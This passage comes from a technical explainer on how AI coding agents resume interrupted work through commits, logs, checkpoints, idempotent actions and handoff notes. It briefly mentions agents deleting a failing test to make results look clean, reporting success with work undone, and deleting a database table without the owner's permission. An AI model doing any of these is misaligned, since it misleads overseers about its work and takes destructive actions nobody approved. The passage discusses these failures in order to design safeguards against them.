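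A commit takes seconds, while a full browser test can take many minutes, so an agent can commit after each small change and save the full tests and the longer log entry for the end of a feature or just before a risky action. The harness can add automatic snapshots between commits, but they contain no explanation of the work.

### When to commit broken code

Sutton's rule works well when the agent can choose its stopping point. An agent with two turns left and a half-built feature must either go back to the last working commit and lose its progress, or save code that fails. Saving the code is usually better, as long as it goes on a work-in-progress branch and the main branch still works.

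The message on such a commit should name the tests that fail, say whether they failed before the agent began, and give the next step. A successor can start from "WIP: login works from the new table; password reset still fails; next, update the reset query", but would have to rediscover all this if the message were "Various changes". If the agent left a test failing on purpose, the message should say so. Otherwise the successor may mistake the failure for a bug and spend hours on it, as the programmer at Industrial Logic did, or may delete the test to make the results look clean.

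Working code needs a label too, because a successor may otherwise rewrite a finished repair. Many repairs in KC and Budathoki's interrupted runs were already finished. A commit that records which tests passed would give the successor a reason to check the repair before rewriting it.

### What belongs in the repository and what in a log

Prabaker and Wilson recommend leaving a timestamped work log and project documentation. The log lists what the agent tried, which faults the evaluator found, what fix the agent applied and whether it worked. The documentation describes the repository and its structure as they are now. The agent should add to the log without rewriting earlier entries, but correct the documentation whenever the project changes. If it mixes the two, a successor may mistake an old entry such as "login is broken" for a current fact.

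The Ralph loop, a simple harness that repeatedly starts an agent on the next task from a list, divides its files similarly. Osmani describes one file for the plan, another for lab notes, and a third for standing rules. He advises keeping the rules short, with each line "earned by a real failure". That is a good test for which lessons in the log should also become rules. A command that failed because of a typing error can stay in the log alone, but the discovery that a single large copy locks customers out should go in both, because a successor that reads only the recent log entries might repeat the mistake.

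All these files can sit in the repository, so anyone who receives the code also gets its history. The complete session log is better kept elsewhere, because it is too long to read at the start of each session and may contain passwords or customer data. Extra detail can also mislead the reader. Prabaker's team tried giving the evaluator the generator's full trajectory but preferred a structured handoff, because the generator's reasoning could pass on its mistaken confidence. A handoff note can then be fairly brief and refer to the files in the repository for the rest.

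### The database migration

In the migration example, the first session would begin with a script that starts a test version of the application with copies of both tables. It would then turn "move the customer database to the new format while the service stays online" into requirements that a later session can check. By the time the run stops, the list might look like this:

| Requirement | How to check it | Status |
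|---|---|---|
| The application can read both tables | Log in as a test customer from each table | Passes |
| Customers can log in during copying | Log in repeatedly while a batch runs | Passes with small batches |
| Every record is in the new table | Compare the tables' record counts and a sample of records | Not finished |
| The application no longer needs the old table | Remove the temporary code and run all tests | Waits for the copying |
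| The old table is gone | Look for it on the server | Blocked: the head of data hasn't agreed |

A true-or-false field, as in Anthropic's list, would be dangerous here. The last requirement would appear as "false", like any other feature waiting to be built, and a successor working through the list might delete the table. The Ralph loop's task list also has a "blocked" status. The migration needs that status and the name of the person who can lift the block.

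The agent would put the code that reads both tables in a single commit, with a message explaining that the code is temporary. It would record the failed attempt to copy all the records at once in the log and the standing rules, and then commit the script that copies in batches. It doesn't need a commit for each batch, because the records are on the server and the code hasn't changed. It also shouldn't rely on a percentage in the progress file, because after a crash the last entry might show 55 percent when the true figure is 60. The entry should therefore include the query that counts the copied records.

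The successor would read these files first, then check that no earlier copying process is still running. It would count the records, test a login and see whether the head of data has replied. None of these checks should change the live database, so the setup script must not restart the copying. If the login test fails, the successor can return the code to an earlier commit, but the records already copied will stay in the new table.

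## Checkpoints and actions that cannot be undone

A commit saves files when the agent chooses, while a checkpoint is usually saved automatically and can hold much more, such as the conversation, the agent's place in a workflow or the memory of running programs. After a crash, the harness loads a checkpoint and the agent continues from there. Whether this is safe depends on what the checkpoint leaves out and on what the agent did between the checkpoint and the crash.

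### What a checkpoint restores

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 agent systems by whether they restore a framework's own record of the run, the project's files, or an entire machine.

LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, is a framework, or software library, for building agents. The developer lays out the work as a graph of nodes, each of which might call the model or a tool. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that LangGraph saves a checkpoint each time the nodes scheduled to run together have finished. The checkpoint holds the messages, the intermediate results and the names of the nodes that run next. After a crash, LangGraph loads the latest checkpoint and, according to LangChain's *Durable execution*, reruns the unfinished node from the beginning rather than from the line where it stopped. If a node crashes while copying the last of five batches of customer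 records, it copies all five again.

Developers can also choose when LangGraph writes its checkpoints to storage. In the fastest mode it writes only when the run ends, so a crash midway leaves nothing to resume from. In the strictest mode, the Python version waits for each write before starting the next step, but the JavaScript version doesn't, so a crash can still lose the most recent checkpoints.

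CrewAI, another framework, saves a checkpoint after each completed task by default. When a run resumes, it skips the completed tasks, reuses their results, and restarts any interrupted task from the beginning. A developer who defines the whole database migration as one task would therefore have no checkpoint until the migration was over. CrewAI can save more often, for example after every call to the model, but this produces many more files and can slow the run. If an automatic save fails, CrewAI logs the failure and carries on, so the operator may not learn of it until a crash. A restored run can also lack some of the original's guardrails (checks on a task's output), because CrewAI doesn't save those the developer wrote as code.

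Neither framework's checkpoints include the project's files, but coding agents' checkpoints often do. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a coding agent that saves all the project's files after every edit or command. It keeps them in a separate "shadow" Git repository, which leaves the programmer's own commits untouched. The user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring doesn't rerun any commands, and the agent continues from whichever conversation the user kept.

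Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, can save files before it changes them. The feature is off by default, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*. When it is on, Hermes takes a snapshot before it edits a file or runs a destructive command such as a deletion, at most once per directory in each turn of the conversation. A rollback restores the files that Hermes changed, keeps any edits the user made afterwards, and removes the last turn of the conversation. The snapshots leave out files larger than 10 megabytes, which would exclude most customer databases even if they were in the project folder.

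Google's command-line agent saves the tool call it was about to make, along with the files and the conversation. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, the agent proposes this call again after a restore, and the user can run, change or ignore it. This gives the user a chance to check whether the action has already happened.

The broadest checkpoints save a whole machine. E2B rents out sandboxes, which are isolated cloud computers where agents can run programs. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* describes a snapshot that saves both the disk and the memory. The developer's code has to request it. A sandbox started from the snapshot resumes the same programs where they were, so only work done after the snapshot has to run again. Network connections drop, and programs must reopen them. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a lighter version that saves only the disk, so the sandbox has to reboot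 and any running programs are lost.

E2B suggests taking a snapshot before a risky operation such as a migration. That works if the database is inside the sandbox. In the running example the database is on a live server, so restoring the snapshot would bring back the copying script but not undo its changes to the table. One snapshot can also start many sandboxes, which is useful for trying several approaches at once. But if the snapshot was taken while the copying script was partway through a batch, every new sandbox would try to finish that batch.

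### Logging each step instead

A checkpoint records the state of the work between steps. Durable execution instead logs the result of every completed step. On recovery, the program restarts from the beginning, but the system supplies the logged results instead of repeating those steps. The program quickly reaches the first step without a logged result and resumes work there.

The difference between restoring a checkpoint and logging each action matters most when one tool does several things. Van Dongen's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* gives the example of a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies just after sending the email, a framework that returns to its last checkpoint runs all three actions again, and the recipient gets the email twice. A framework with a log entry for each completed action runs only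 the database write.

Van Dongen writes for Restate, which sells a durable execution system, and the article ends by recommending it. Some of the criticism is too broad. LangGraph keeps the results of parallel nodes that finished, whereas the article says that if one of ten parallel research agents fails, some or all of them often have to redo their work. LangGraph developers can also wrap each outside call in a "task" whose result the framework saves, which gives the three-action tool much the same protection if the developer remembers to do it. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* shows how to run LangGraph on Temporal, a rival to Restate's system, and let Temporal do the saving.

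The article is more convincing on crash recovery. A library that runs inside a process can't detect that process's death, so something outside it has to detect the crash and restart the run. In case the old process is still running alongside its replacement, van Dongen recommends numbering each attempt and having the log reject entries from earlier ones. This protects the log, but the old process could still make another payment unless the payment service checks the number too.

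The code may also change while a run is paused. Suppose a fraud-detection tool scores transactions from 0 to 10, and the developers replace it with a version that scores them from 0 to 100. An agent that received a 10 from the old tool and resumes with the new one will read the most suspicious score possible as a safe one. Restate avoids this by finishing each run on the version of the code that started it. This is sensible for tool definitions, but a run that has waited a month for approval will resume with bugs the developers have since fixed.

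Even a system that logs every step can repeat an action. If the process dies after sending an email but before logging it, the system will send the email again. LlamaIndex's *Durable workflows* explains that its framework reruns an interrupted step from the beginning, so developers must make sure that repeating it is safe. A textbook chapter from Manning calls exactly-once behaviour an ideal that is often unattainable. Durable execution reduces the work that might run twice from a whole node or task to a single call.

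Ordinary resumption often works correctly. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes tests with real models that count how many times a tool takes effect. On OpenAI's agent framework, an agent made one charge, and a new process that restored the saved session didn't charge again. On LangGraph, an agent paused for approval, made its call once after approval, and didn't repeat it when the testers sent a stray second instruction to resume. In both cases the saved record already included the finished call. The testers did find a violation when they forked a run by starting a second branch from an earlier checkpoint. LangGraph reruns every node after the chosen checkpoint, including any requests to outside services.

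### When a faithful restore gives a false picture

A restore can go wrong even if every saved item comes back unchanged. Wu and colleagues identify five ways this happens. To find out how common they are, they ran 347 tasks from two sets of benchmarks on each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Cline, Hermes and E2B), for a total of 1,735 runs. They then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and compared the result with the original.

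| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The framework's record shows that a script passed its tests, but the machine restarts with an older script | 67.2% |
| Saved parts come from different moments | The conversation describes a repaired file, but the restored file dates from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
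| A repeated step turns out differently | A test on a random sample of records finds a fault the first time and misses it the second | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint predates an outside effect | A cloud service issues a password, the agent restarts before recording it and requests another, and the first stays valid with nobody tracking it | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted a mismatch as a problem if it involved something that could change the task's outcome, whether or not the task would have failed, so these percentages are not failure rates. An agent that repeats a step differently may also do it better the second time.

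The problems differed greatly by type of checkpoint. The frameworks' checkpoints omitted something relevant in 300 of 347 runs on LangGraph and 328 on CrewAI, mostly because they don't cover files. The restored parts didn't match each other in 249 runs on Cline and 240 on Hermes. Cline lets the user restore files and conversation separately, and Hermes removes only one turn of conversation however far back the files go. E2B had neither problem in any run, because a machine snapshot saves everything in the sandbox at the same instant. But a snapshot couldn't prevent repeated steps from turning out differently, which happened in 175 runs.

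The 2.3 percent for outside effects is low because few of the benchmark tasks involved sending messages, making payments or changing anything else beyond the test machine. The figure is therefore a poor guide to agents that routinely do these things. In the database migration, outside effects would probably be the most serious of the five problems.

Some of the trouble comes from how agents word their saved records. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the saved records whose meaning depends on when someone reads them. The most common were "now", with 222 uses, and "current state", with 178. If an agent saves "the old table is complete now" and resumes two days later, that sentence may no longer be true, but "the old table was complete at 14:20 on 3 March" still will be. Wu and colleagues also found that repeated steps diverged more when the saved record left the procedure or the test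 of success open, so an agent should write down the order of the remaining steps and how to tell that each has worked.

### Resuming runs that last a day

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives an unusually practical account of resuming interrupted work. In its benchmark, agents do AI research, such as finding a better way to split scientific text into tokens, in runs of 12 to 24 hours. Rate limits, network failures and crashes interrupted many of these runs, and restarting them from the beginning would have cost too much.

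One agent's harness saves the full transcript after every turn. To resume, it loads the transcript into a new session and prompts the agent to continue. If a crash interrupted a tool call, the transcript ends with a request that has no result. The harness deletes this request to avoid confusing the model.

The deletion is probably harmless for research in an isolated environment, where the worst outcome is usually a repeated experiment. In the migration, the deleted request might be the only record that a batch had started. It would be safer to keep the request and mark its outcome as unknown, so that the successor counts the copied records before doing anything else.

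Commercial coding agents needed more work. Claude Code's own resume function was unreliable at the time, so the harness pasted up to 140,000 characters of the old transcript into a new session's prompt and cut off the rest. Garikaparthi and colleagues found this crude method was enough to keep runs going. Codex had a worse fault. After several failed retries, it could start a new conversation without reporting an error, and the agent would lose all its context on the task. The harness now stops Codex when the conversation's identifier changes and resumes the original conversation.

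The harness also carries forward the cost of earlier sessions, including an estimate for any session that crashed before reporting its cost. Otherwise, a run that crashed often enough could exceed its budget several times over.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a tool that can save checkpoints during long test runs. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, the tool can save the transcript every ten minutes, along with any files the task's designer has listed. Most agents don't yet support this, and with those agents the tool saves nothing and gives no error, even if the operator has switched checkpoints on. METR advises operators to confirm on a short run that checkpoints exist before relying on them for several days. An operator may change the scoring method before resuming, but changing the agent can make the checkpoint unusable.

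A successor working from a transcript has to read through it to work out where the task stands. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that information in a separate record. Its harness follows a "runbook", a file that divides the work into phases such as planning, implementation, repair and handoff, and lists the conditions for moving from one to the next. For each run, StateM records the current phase, earlier phase changes, the result of every check and where to find the evidence. After a crash or a compaction, the agent requests this record instead of reconstructing its position from the transcript.

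When an agent asks to enter the next phase, StateM first runs the checks for leaving the current one. If a check fails, the run stays in its current phase and StateM records the failure. StateM also distinguishes a finished run from one that is waiting for something outside it, so a successor would not mistake a migration awaiting permission for a completed one.

Qin and colleagues say their record can't restore work that the agent never saved or reasoning that the model didn't write down, and it can't reverse actions in the outside world. They advise developers to make commands that run between phases safe to repeat, because these may run twice after a crash. With StateM, GPT-5.5 solved 92.1 percent of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 83.1 percent in a published result without it. That gain comes from the whole system, including advice that the runbook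 had accumulated from earlier failures, and doesn't measure how well interrupted runs resume.

### Actions that outlast the checkpoint

An agent can't protect itself from crashes just by choosing whether to save before or after an action. If it pays a supplier and crashes before recording the payment, it pays again when it resumes. If it records the payment first and crashes before making it, the supplier never gets paid. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and stopped each one between the action and the record. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. Because the test always stopped the workflow at the worst moment, these figures don't measure how often the problem arises in practice.

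The simplest solution is to make the action idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a balance to 600 is idempotent, but adding 100 to it is not. In the migration, the copying script can safely repeat a batch if it skips every customer whose number is already in the new table. It should skip these customers rather than overwrite their rows, because a customer may have changed their address in the new table since the first copy.

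Repeating a payment request can pay twice, but many services prevent this if the caller attaches a unique identifier, known as an idempotency key. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the result of the first and doesn't pay again. This only works if the retry uses the same key. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a model restored from a checkpoint generates a new reference, so the bank accepts the retry as a new payment. The harness should therefore create the key itself and save it before sending the request. If a service doesn't accept keys, the successor can request a list of recent payments before trying again.

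Some actions can't be repeated safely or taken back, but a compensating action can counteract them, such as a refund for a payment or a correction for a mistaken email. The 1987 database paper "Sagas" describes a method based on this idea. A saga divides a long job into steps and gives each step its own compensating action. If a later step fails and the job can't continue, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps already finished, normally in reverse order. In the migration, the compensating action for each batch would be to delete that batch's records from the new table.

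Compensation rarely restores the original situation completely. A refund doesn't cancel the overdraft fee that the payment caused, and customers can't get back the hour in which they couldn't log in. Compensation also requires a record of what to reverse. In the example of the cloud password, the agent can't cancel the first password because it restarted before recording that the password existed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If one of those records later proves wrong, the operator can list the effects that need compensation. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

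### Completing only what remains

Idempotent and compensating actions limit the damage from a repeated step, but a successor still has to work out which steps are left. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem as residual completion, which means finishing what remains of a request without undoing or repeating what has already been settled.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice, and the payment goes through. A second model then takes over before the first has sent the receipt. If the second model starts again, it pays the invoice a second time. If it picks a different invoice, it overrides the user's confirmed choice. If it sees the successful payment and reports that the task is done, the receipt never arrives. The second model should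 send the receipt, check that it was delivered, and only then report success.

The successor would have to follow the user's confirmed choice of INV-42 even if the handoff had come before the payment. No outside system would have changed by then, so neither the project's files nor the bank's records would show the choice.

Deng and colleagues define a valid continuation, σ, by three conditions:

Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; F) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

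The continuation must be executable from s, the state the first model actually reached. It must preserve F, the fixed progress, meaning the choices the user has accepted and the effects that have already occurred. It must also complete every obligation in O, the set of things the request still requires. In the example, s includes the paid invoice and the receipt file, F contains the choice of INV-42 and the payment, and O contains the delivery of the receipt.

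The system first writes these facts into a contract, before the successor proposes anything. It draws on the original request, the first model's trajectory, the current state, the descriptions of the available tools, and the receipts those tools returned. The contract lists the effects to protect, the facts the successor may rely on, the open obligations, the tools it may use, and the effects it may cause. Fixed rules extract the obligations for tasks with a regular structure, and a language model extracts them for customer-service conversations. The system then freezes the contract so that the successor can't drop an obligation by leaving it out of the plan.

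Next, the successor must submit a plan for all the remaining work before it can change anything in the live system. A guard that checks one action at a time can block a second payment, but it can't detect a missing email, because there is no action to check. A complete plan exposes the omission, because each step lists the obligations it covers and the steps together must cover every obligation in the contract. The system also checks that each step uses a permitted tool, that its inputs come from a known source, and that nothing in the plan would undo or repeat the protected effects. If the plan fails any of these checks, the successor can submit another one against the same contract.

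Some steps depend on results that don't exist yet. To check that a receipt was delivered, for example, the successor needs the identifier that the email service assigns when the receipt is sent. Where possible, the successor can plan in an isolated copy of the environment, where it can "send" the receipt without anyone receiving it. The copy's identifiers won't match the real ones, so the plan refers to "the identifier returned by the send step" and the system fills in the real value later.

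During execution, only evidence from the live system can fulfil an obligation. A successful test on the copy isn't enough, and neither is a statement from the model that it has sent the receipt. If a live action fails or returns an unexpected receipt, the system stops without trying to reverse the steps it has already taken. A new attempt needs a new contract based on the current state.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, including simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. When GPT-5.4-mini began the tasks and the more expensive GPT-5.5 took over, the pair averaged 70.8 percent across the benchmarks. GPT-5.5 alone averaged 69.6 percent, and the pair cost 34.6 percent as much. When GPT-5.6 Luna began and GPT-5.6 Sol took over, the pair scored 70.8 percent, compared with 70.0 percent for Sol alone, at 22 percent of the cost. The differences in accuracy are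 small enough to count as a tie, so the benefit is the lower cost.

Part of that saving has nothing to do with contracts. The stronger model took over in about 60 percent of tasks on average, and in only 20 percent of those in the simulated shop. A better test of the method compares different ways of taking over from the same point:

| How GPT-5.5 takes over | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
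| Continues directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| Receives the contract, with actions checked one at a time | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| Also plans the whole remainder | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| Also has the plan checked and needs live evidence | 70.8% | $38.80 |

Continuing directly was hardly better than leaving the task to GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 58.5 percent alone. Ganz and colleagues similarly found that stronger models did better on coding tasks without the weaker model's history. The contract seems to give the successor the settled facts without the confusion around them in the trajectory. It also cost an average of only 21 cents per benchmark to produce.

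The method doesn't fully make up for a bad start. When Claude Haiku 4.5 began the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol finished them, the pair scored five points lower than Sol alone and cost 57 percent as much. The contract protects accepted choices, even bad ones, so if the first model persuaded the user to confirm the wrong invoice, the successor will send the receipt for it. The method also depends on tools that return reliable receipts, which an old internal database may not do.

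Its main weakness is that the contract may be incomplete. Deng and colleagues prove that a continuation which passes every check satisfies the contract, assuming that the checks and the live evidence are sound. But it satisfies the user's request only if the contract is complete. In an audit, the system found 62 of 68 obligations to make a lasting change. The six it missed were changes that the request implied without naming what had to change. Later checks happened to block four of those tasks, but in the other two the system reported success with work undone. Because the contract is frozen, a successor that notices a missing obligation cannot add it during that attempt.

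## Writing the handoff note

The contract in *Do Not Restart* depends on tools that return receipts and on software that can check a whole plan. A simpler method is to have a model describe the work in ordinary language. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor mostly do this when the context window is nearly full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). After this step, called compaction, the agent can still reread its files, but it can't recover a rule stated only in the conversation unless the summary includes it.

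*RECAP* (2026) includes a typical instruction. The model must write "a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the original task", covering progress and key decisions, important constraints and observations, the remaining steps, and any data needed to continue.

To measure how much a handoff note helps, researchers have to stop a run, keep the files exactly as they are, and change only what the successor reads about the earlier work. In an ordinary run, they can't separate the note's effect from the effect of the files or from any difference in programming skill between the successor and its predecessor.

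### An experiment that changed only the note

KC and Budathoki did this with 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects that uses hidden tests to check whether a repair works. Each task would take a programmer between 15 minutes and four hours. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, started every task.

The researchers chose where to stop by a fixed rule, so they couldn't pick the promising moments. They used the state of the work at 181 handoff points: 75 just after the first edit to the program's code, 75 just after the first test or similar check that followed an edit, and 31 just after the first edit that followed a failed check. The other runs had no edit after a failed check.

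At each point, four successors started from identical files. One received only the files and the original task. Another also received the full log of the predecessor's commands, edits and outputs. Instead of the log, the third received a free-form summary and the fourth received a structured note with fixed fields. All four had instructions to check any notes against the files, and to leave the existing changes alone if those changes already solved the task. KC and Budathoki repeated this with three successor models (Qwen again, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2), for 2,172 runs in total.

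They measured effort in events, where a model's action and the tool's reply count separately. With Qwen as the successor, the medians were:

| What the successor received | First prompt (characters) | Events | Total prompt tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 87,000 | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Files and free summary | 9,800 | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
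| Files and structured note | 10,000 | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

Gemma needed a median of 49 events with files only, 21 with the log, 33 with a summary and 39 with a structured note. Devstral needed 175, 73, 123 and 125 in the same conditions. Across the three models, the log cut the median number of events by 57 to 59 percent, and the summary and structured note cut it by 20 to 46 percent. Prompt tokens fell by 42 to 63 percent.

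Those percentages compare medians. When KC and Budathoki paired each run with the files-only run from the same handoff point, the typical saving was smaller. For structured notes, the 95 percent confidence interval was 24 to 34 percent with Qwen, 17 to 28 percent with Devstral and 1 to 18 percent with Gemma. The notes saved effort with every model, but a team using Gemma might hardly notice the saving.

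### Why a longer first prompt can cost less

The full log made the first prompt twelve times as long, yet Qwen processed half as many tokens in total. This happens because the harness sends the whole history again at every step. If the first prompt has *p* tokens, each step adds *g* tokens, and the successor takes *n* steps, the total is

*n·p + g·n(n − 1)/2*

The total text resent from the first prompt grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total resent from everything after it grows roughly with the square of that number. Reducing the number of steps therefore matters more than keeping the first prompt short.

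Suppose each step adds 1,200 tokens, and a token is about four characters. A successor that has only the files starts at about 2,000 tokens, takes 50 steps and uses 1.57 million tokens in total. With the log, it starts at 22,000, takes 20 steps and uses 670,000. With a note, it starts at 2,500, takes 27 steps and uses 490,000. These totals are close to the measured ones. Many providers charge less for text they have already processed, but even with an 80 percent discount, the note in this example would cut the cost by about two-thirds compared with having only the files.

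The measured totals exclude the tokens used to write the note. A model has to read the log once, about 20,000 tokens here, and write at most 1,600 tokens, which is little compared with the roughly one million tokens that Qwen saved. In longer work, the log is a poor substitute for a note because it keeps growing and after a day may no longer fit in the context window.

### Why solved rates moved less

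The log raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. The notes raised it by 9.4 to 10.5 points with Devstral, but by only 1.1 to 5.0 points with Qwen and Gemma, and these smaller gains could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the successors had plenty of time. Each could take up to 500 steps over four hours, so one that lacked information could usually rediscover it and still finish. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a much tighter limit in *CompAct-Bench*, using 96 coding tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, kept the files, and had Opus 4.8 continue with no more actions than the original run had needed from that point. Some successors also received a summary a tenth as long as the history. Twelve models wrote the summaries, and the table gives the average result.

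| Run stopped at | Solved with files only | Solved with files and summary |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

When there was no time to spare, missing information led to failed tasks. The summary added about 14 points at the middle and late stops but nothing at the early one. Each row covers a different set of 31 to 33 tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

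The early result makes sense, because an agent a quarter of the way through a repair has found little that isn't in the code. KC and Budathoki found much the same. Just after the first edit, a structured note changed the solved rate by between −1.3 and +4.0 points, depending on the successor. Just after the first check, it added 4.0 to 14.7 points. By then the predecessor has run a check, and the files show neither what it tested nor the result. After a failed check and a further edit, the successor also needs the reason for the new edit. A note at that stage added 9.7 points for Qwen and 16.1 for Devstral, but nothing for Gemma. There were only 31 handoff points of this kind, so Qwen's gain amounts to three repairs.

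A note also can't make the successor a better programmer. At the 110 points where the repair was unfinished, successors given only the files solved 14 to 24 percent, and the best kind of context raised this to only 24 to 28 percent. Many of these repairs were probably too hard for models of this size.

The repair was already finished at 61 of the 181 points, and notes helped at least as much there, because a good note can keep a successor from damaging finished work. Devstral spoiled 14 of those 61 repairs when given only the files, but only 4 with a structured note. Across the three models, structured notes led to 29 more solved runs than files alone, and 16 of those 29 were finished repairs that the successor left intact.

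### Weak points in the design

The main study ran each combination of handoff point, context and successor only once, although language models can behave differently from one attempt to the next. KC and Budathoki reran 40 of the Qwen handoff points three times each, and context again cut the median number of events by 43 to 59 percent. In another check, of 6,120 runs, they had Gemma and Devstral begin the tasks. With Devstral as the successor, notes cut the number of events by 21 to 30 percent whichever model had started the work. The confidence intervals are probably still too narrow, because the analysis treats up to three handoff points from the same task as independent.

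The structured notes may also have revealed whether the repair was finished, a hint that no real successor would get. Software filled in a "continuation-state label", which reads "unresolved; needs completion" in the printed example. KC and Budathoki also use "needs completion" for repositories whose repair the official tests reject, so the label may have come from the official result. They state that the free summaries and the model-written fields draw on no hidden tests, but that statement doesn't cover the fields that software filled.

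The results suggest that any such leak made little difference. It would have helped most with finished repairs, by showing that no work remained. Successors with structured notes left 175 of 183 finished repairs intact, and successors with free summaries, which have no label, left 176 intact. The comparison between notes and files alone therefore doesn't depend on the label, but the comparison between the two kinds of note is less certain, because the structured notes might have done worse without it.

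All three models are much smaller than the leading ones, and none of the tasks involved a payment, a live server or a person's permission. The savings could be smaller for a stronger model that rediscovers missing information quickly, or larger for work like the database migration, where some of that information can't be rediscovered.

### Free text or fixed fields

Neither format was clearly better. Every successor needed slightly fewer events with free summaries, but each format led to 252 solved runs out of 543.

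Each handoff format failed in at least one repair where another succeeded. In a repair to the documentation tool Sphinx, only the successor with a structured note succeeded. The note identified the fault, the relevant test and a doubt about the predecessor's partial fix. In a repair to the testing tool pytest, the successors with the full log and the free summary succeeded, but the one with the structured note failed. That note left it unclear whether the last check had passed. In another Sphinx repair, only the successor with the full log succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, so some may be due to chance.

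In *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) compared a free format with a fixed one while training a small model to find the files that a bug report concerns. The prompt for the free format only suggested headings. The prompt for the fixed format required four sections (state, evidence, open questions and next steps), and the harness rejected any reply without them. The model's performance peaked higher with the free format but improved more steadily with the fixed one.

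The better argument for fixed fields is that software can fill some of them and check others. Pandey's *Handover* describes an agent that relied on an old note, so it reviewed a branch 288 commits behind the main one and reported faults that people had mostly fixed already. Pandey's format therefore begins with a short header that gives the commit at which the note was true, the first action to take, a command that verifies the work, and a status. A small program counts the commits made since then, reruns the command, and rejects the status "done" if the header has no command.

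The evidence that this format helps is slight. Pandey set traps in three projects and ran each condition once. In the first attempt, even the agent without a note avoided every trap, because comments in the code revealed the answers. After Pandey removed the comments, only the agent with the full note avoided reintroducing a pricing bug that someone had already fixed, and the other two traps showed no difference between conditions. Still, the checks take little compute and don't use a language model, so they are worth having even with little evidence.

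### What goes in each field

The structured note in the handoff debt study has 14 fields. Software fills seven of them, and a model fills the other seven. Several fields overlap, and seven headings cover most of the content.

Software can use Git to list the changed files. The list should give the current commit. It should also include scratch files and other leftovers, so that the successor doesn't mistake a throwaway script for part of the product. It won't include changes outside the repository. The study's format has no field for those, presumably because its tasks had none, so a note for the migration has to add them.

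Software can also record the last check by copying the exact command and its output from the log. When KC and Budathoki read failed runs, they found notes that summarized the work but left out the one command the successor needed. The entry must also show whether the check ran before or after the latest edit, since a test that passed before the edit doesn't show that the current code works.

The agent has to describe the work completed, because a list of files doesn't show which part of the task each change was for. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary desktop programs, recommends separating the actions an agent issued, the effects it observed, and the claims of completion it hasn't confirmed. An agent that clicks "export" has issued a command, but it has evidence of success only once it sees the saved file. In the migration, the note should list batches the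 agent has only sent to the server separately from those whose records it has counted.

The agent has to pick out the failed attempts that a sensible successor might repeat, and explain why they failed. Software can find every command that returned an error, but most of those are typing mistakes. The reason for a failure determines whether the approach is worth another try: rerunning a copy may work if the network dropped the first time, but not if the copy locked customers out, because it will do so again.

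The logs won't show what the agent was unsure about unless it writes that down. An entry such as "some edge cases may need testing" is too general to help, because it is true of almost any program. A useful entry states one specific doubt and how to settle it. This field also protects against a problem KC and Budathoki saw in several runs, where the successor trusted the predecessor's interpretation and followed it to a dead end. If the predecessor marks a diagnosis as a guess, the successor has a reason to test it first.

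The note's entry on rollback risk explains what would go wrong if the successor undid the agent's changes. Software can identify the last commit that passed its tests, but the agent has to add what else depends on the newer code, such as records that only the new version can read.

The next action should be specific enough to start on immediately and consistent with the rest of the note. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that recorded an unresolved syntax error but listed finishing without further work as the next action. The program then failed with a syntax error. The summary had both fields, so it would have passed a check for missing headings. A harness can catch the most obvious contradictions by rejecting "finished" as the next action when the last check failed.

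### A bad note and a good one

An agent that stops partway through the customer database migration might leave this note:

> The migration is going well. The application now supports the new format. Most customers have been copied, though copying in batches is slow. The remaining work is to finish the copying and clean up the old table.

Every sentence in the note is accurate, but a successor relying on it could still make both of the worst mistakes. The successor knows that the batches are slow but not why they exist, so it may try a single large copy and lock customers out. It may also read "clean up the old table" as a task and delete the table without permission. It can't tell how many records "most" means, or whether a batch was running when the work stopped.

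A better note takes about a minute to read:

| Field | Entry | Filled by |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | `customers.py` reads both tables, temporarily. `copy_batches.py` is new. Commit 4f2a9c, no unsaved edits. | Software, with the purposes added by the agent |
| Last check | Test logins from both tables passed at 14:20 on 3 March, after the last edit. Command: `test_login --both`. | Software |
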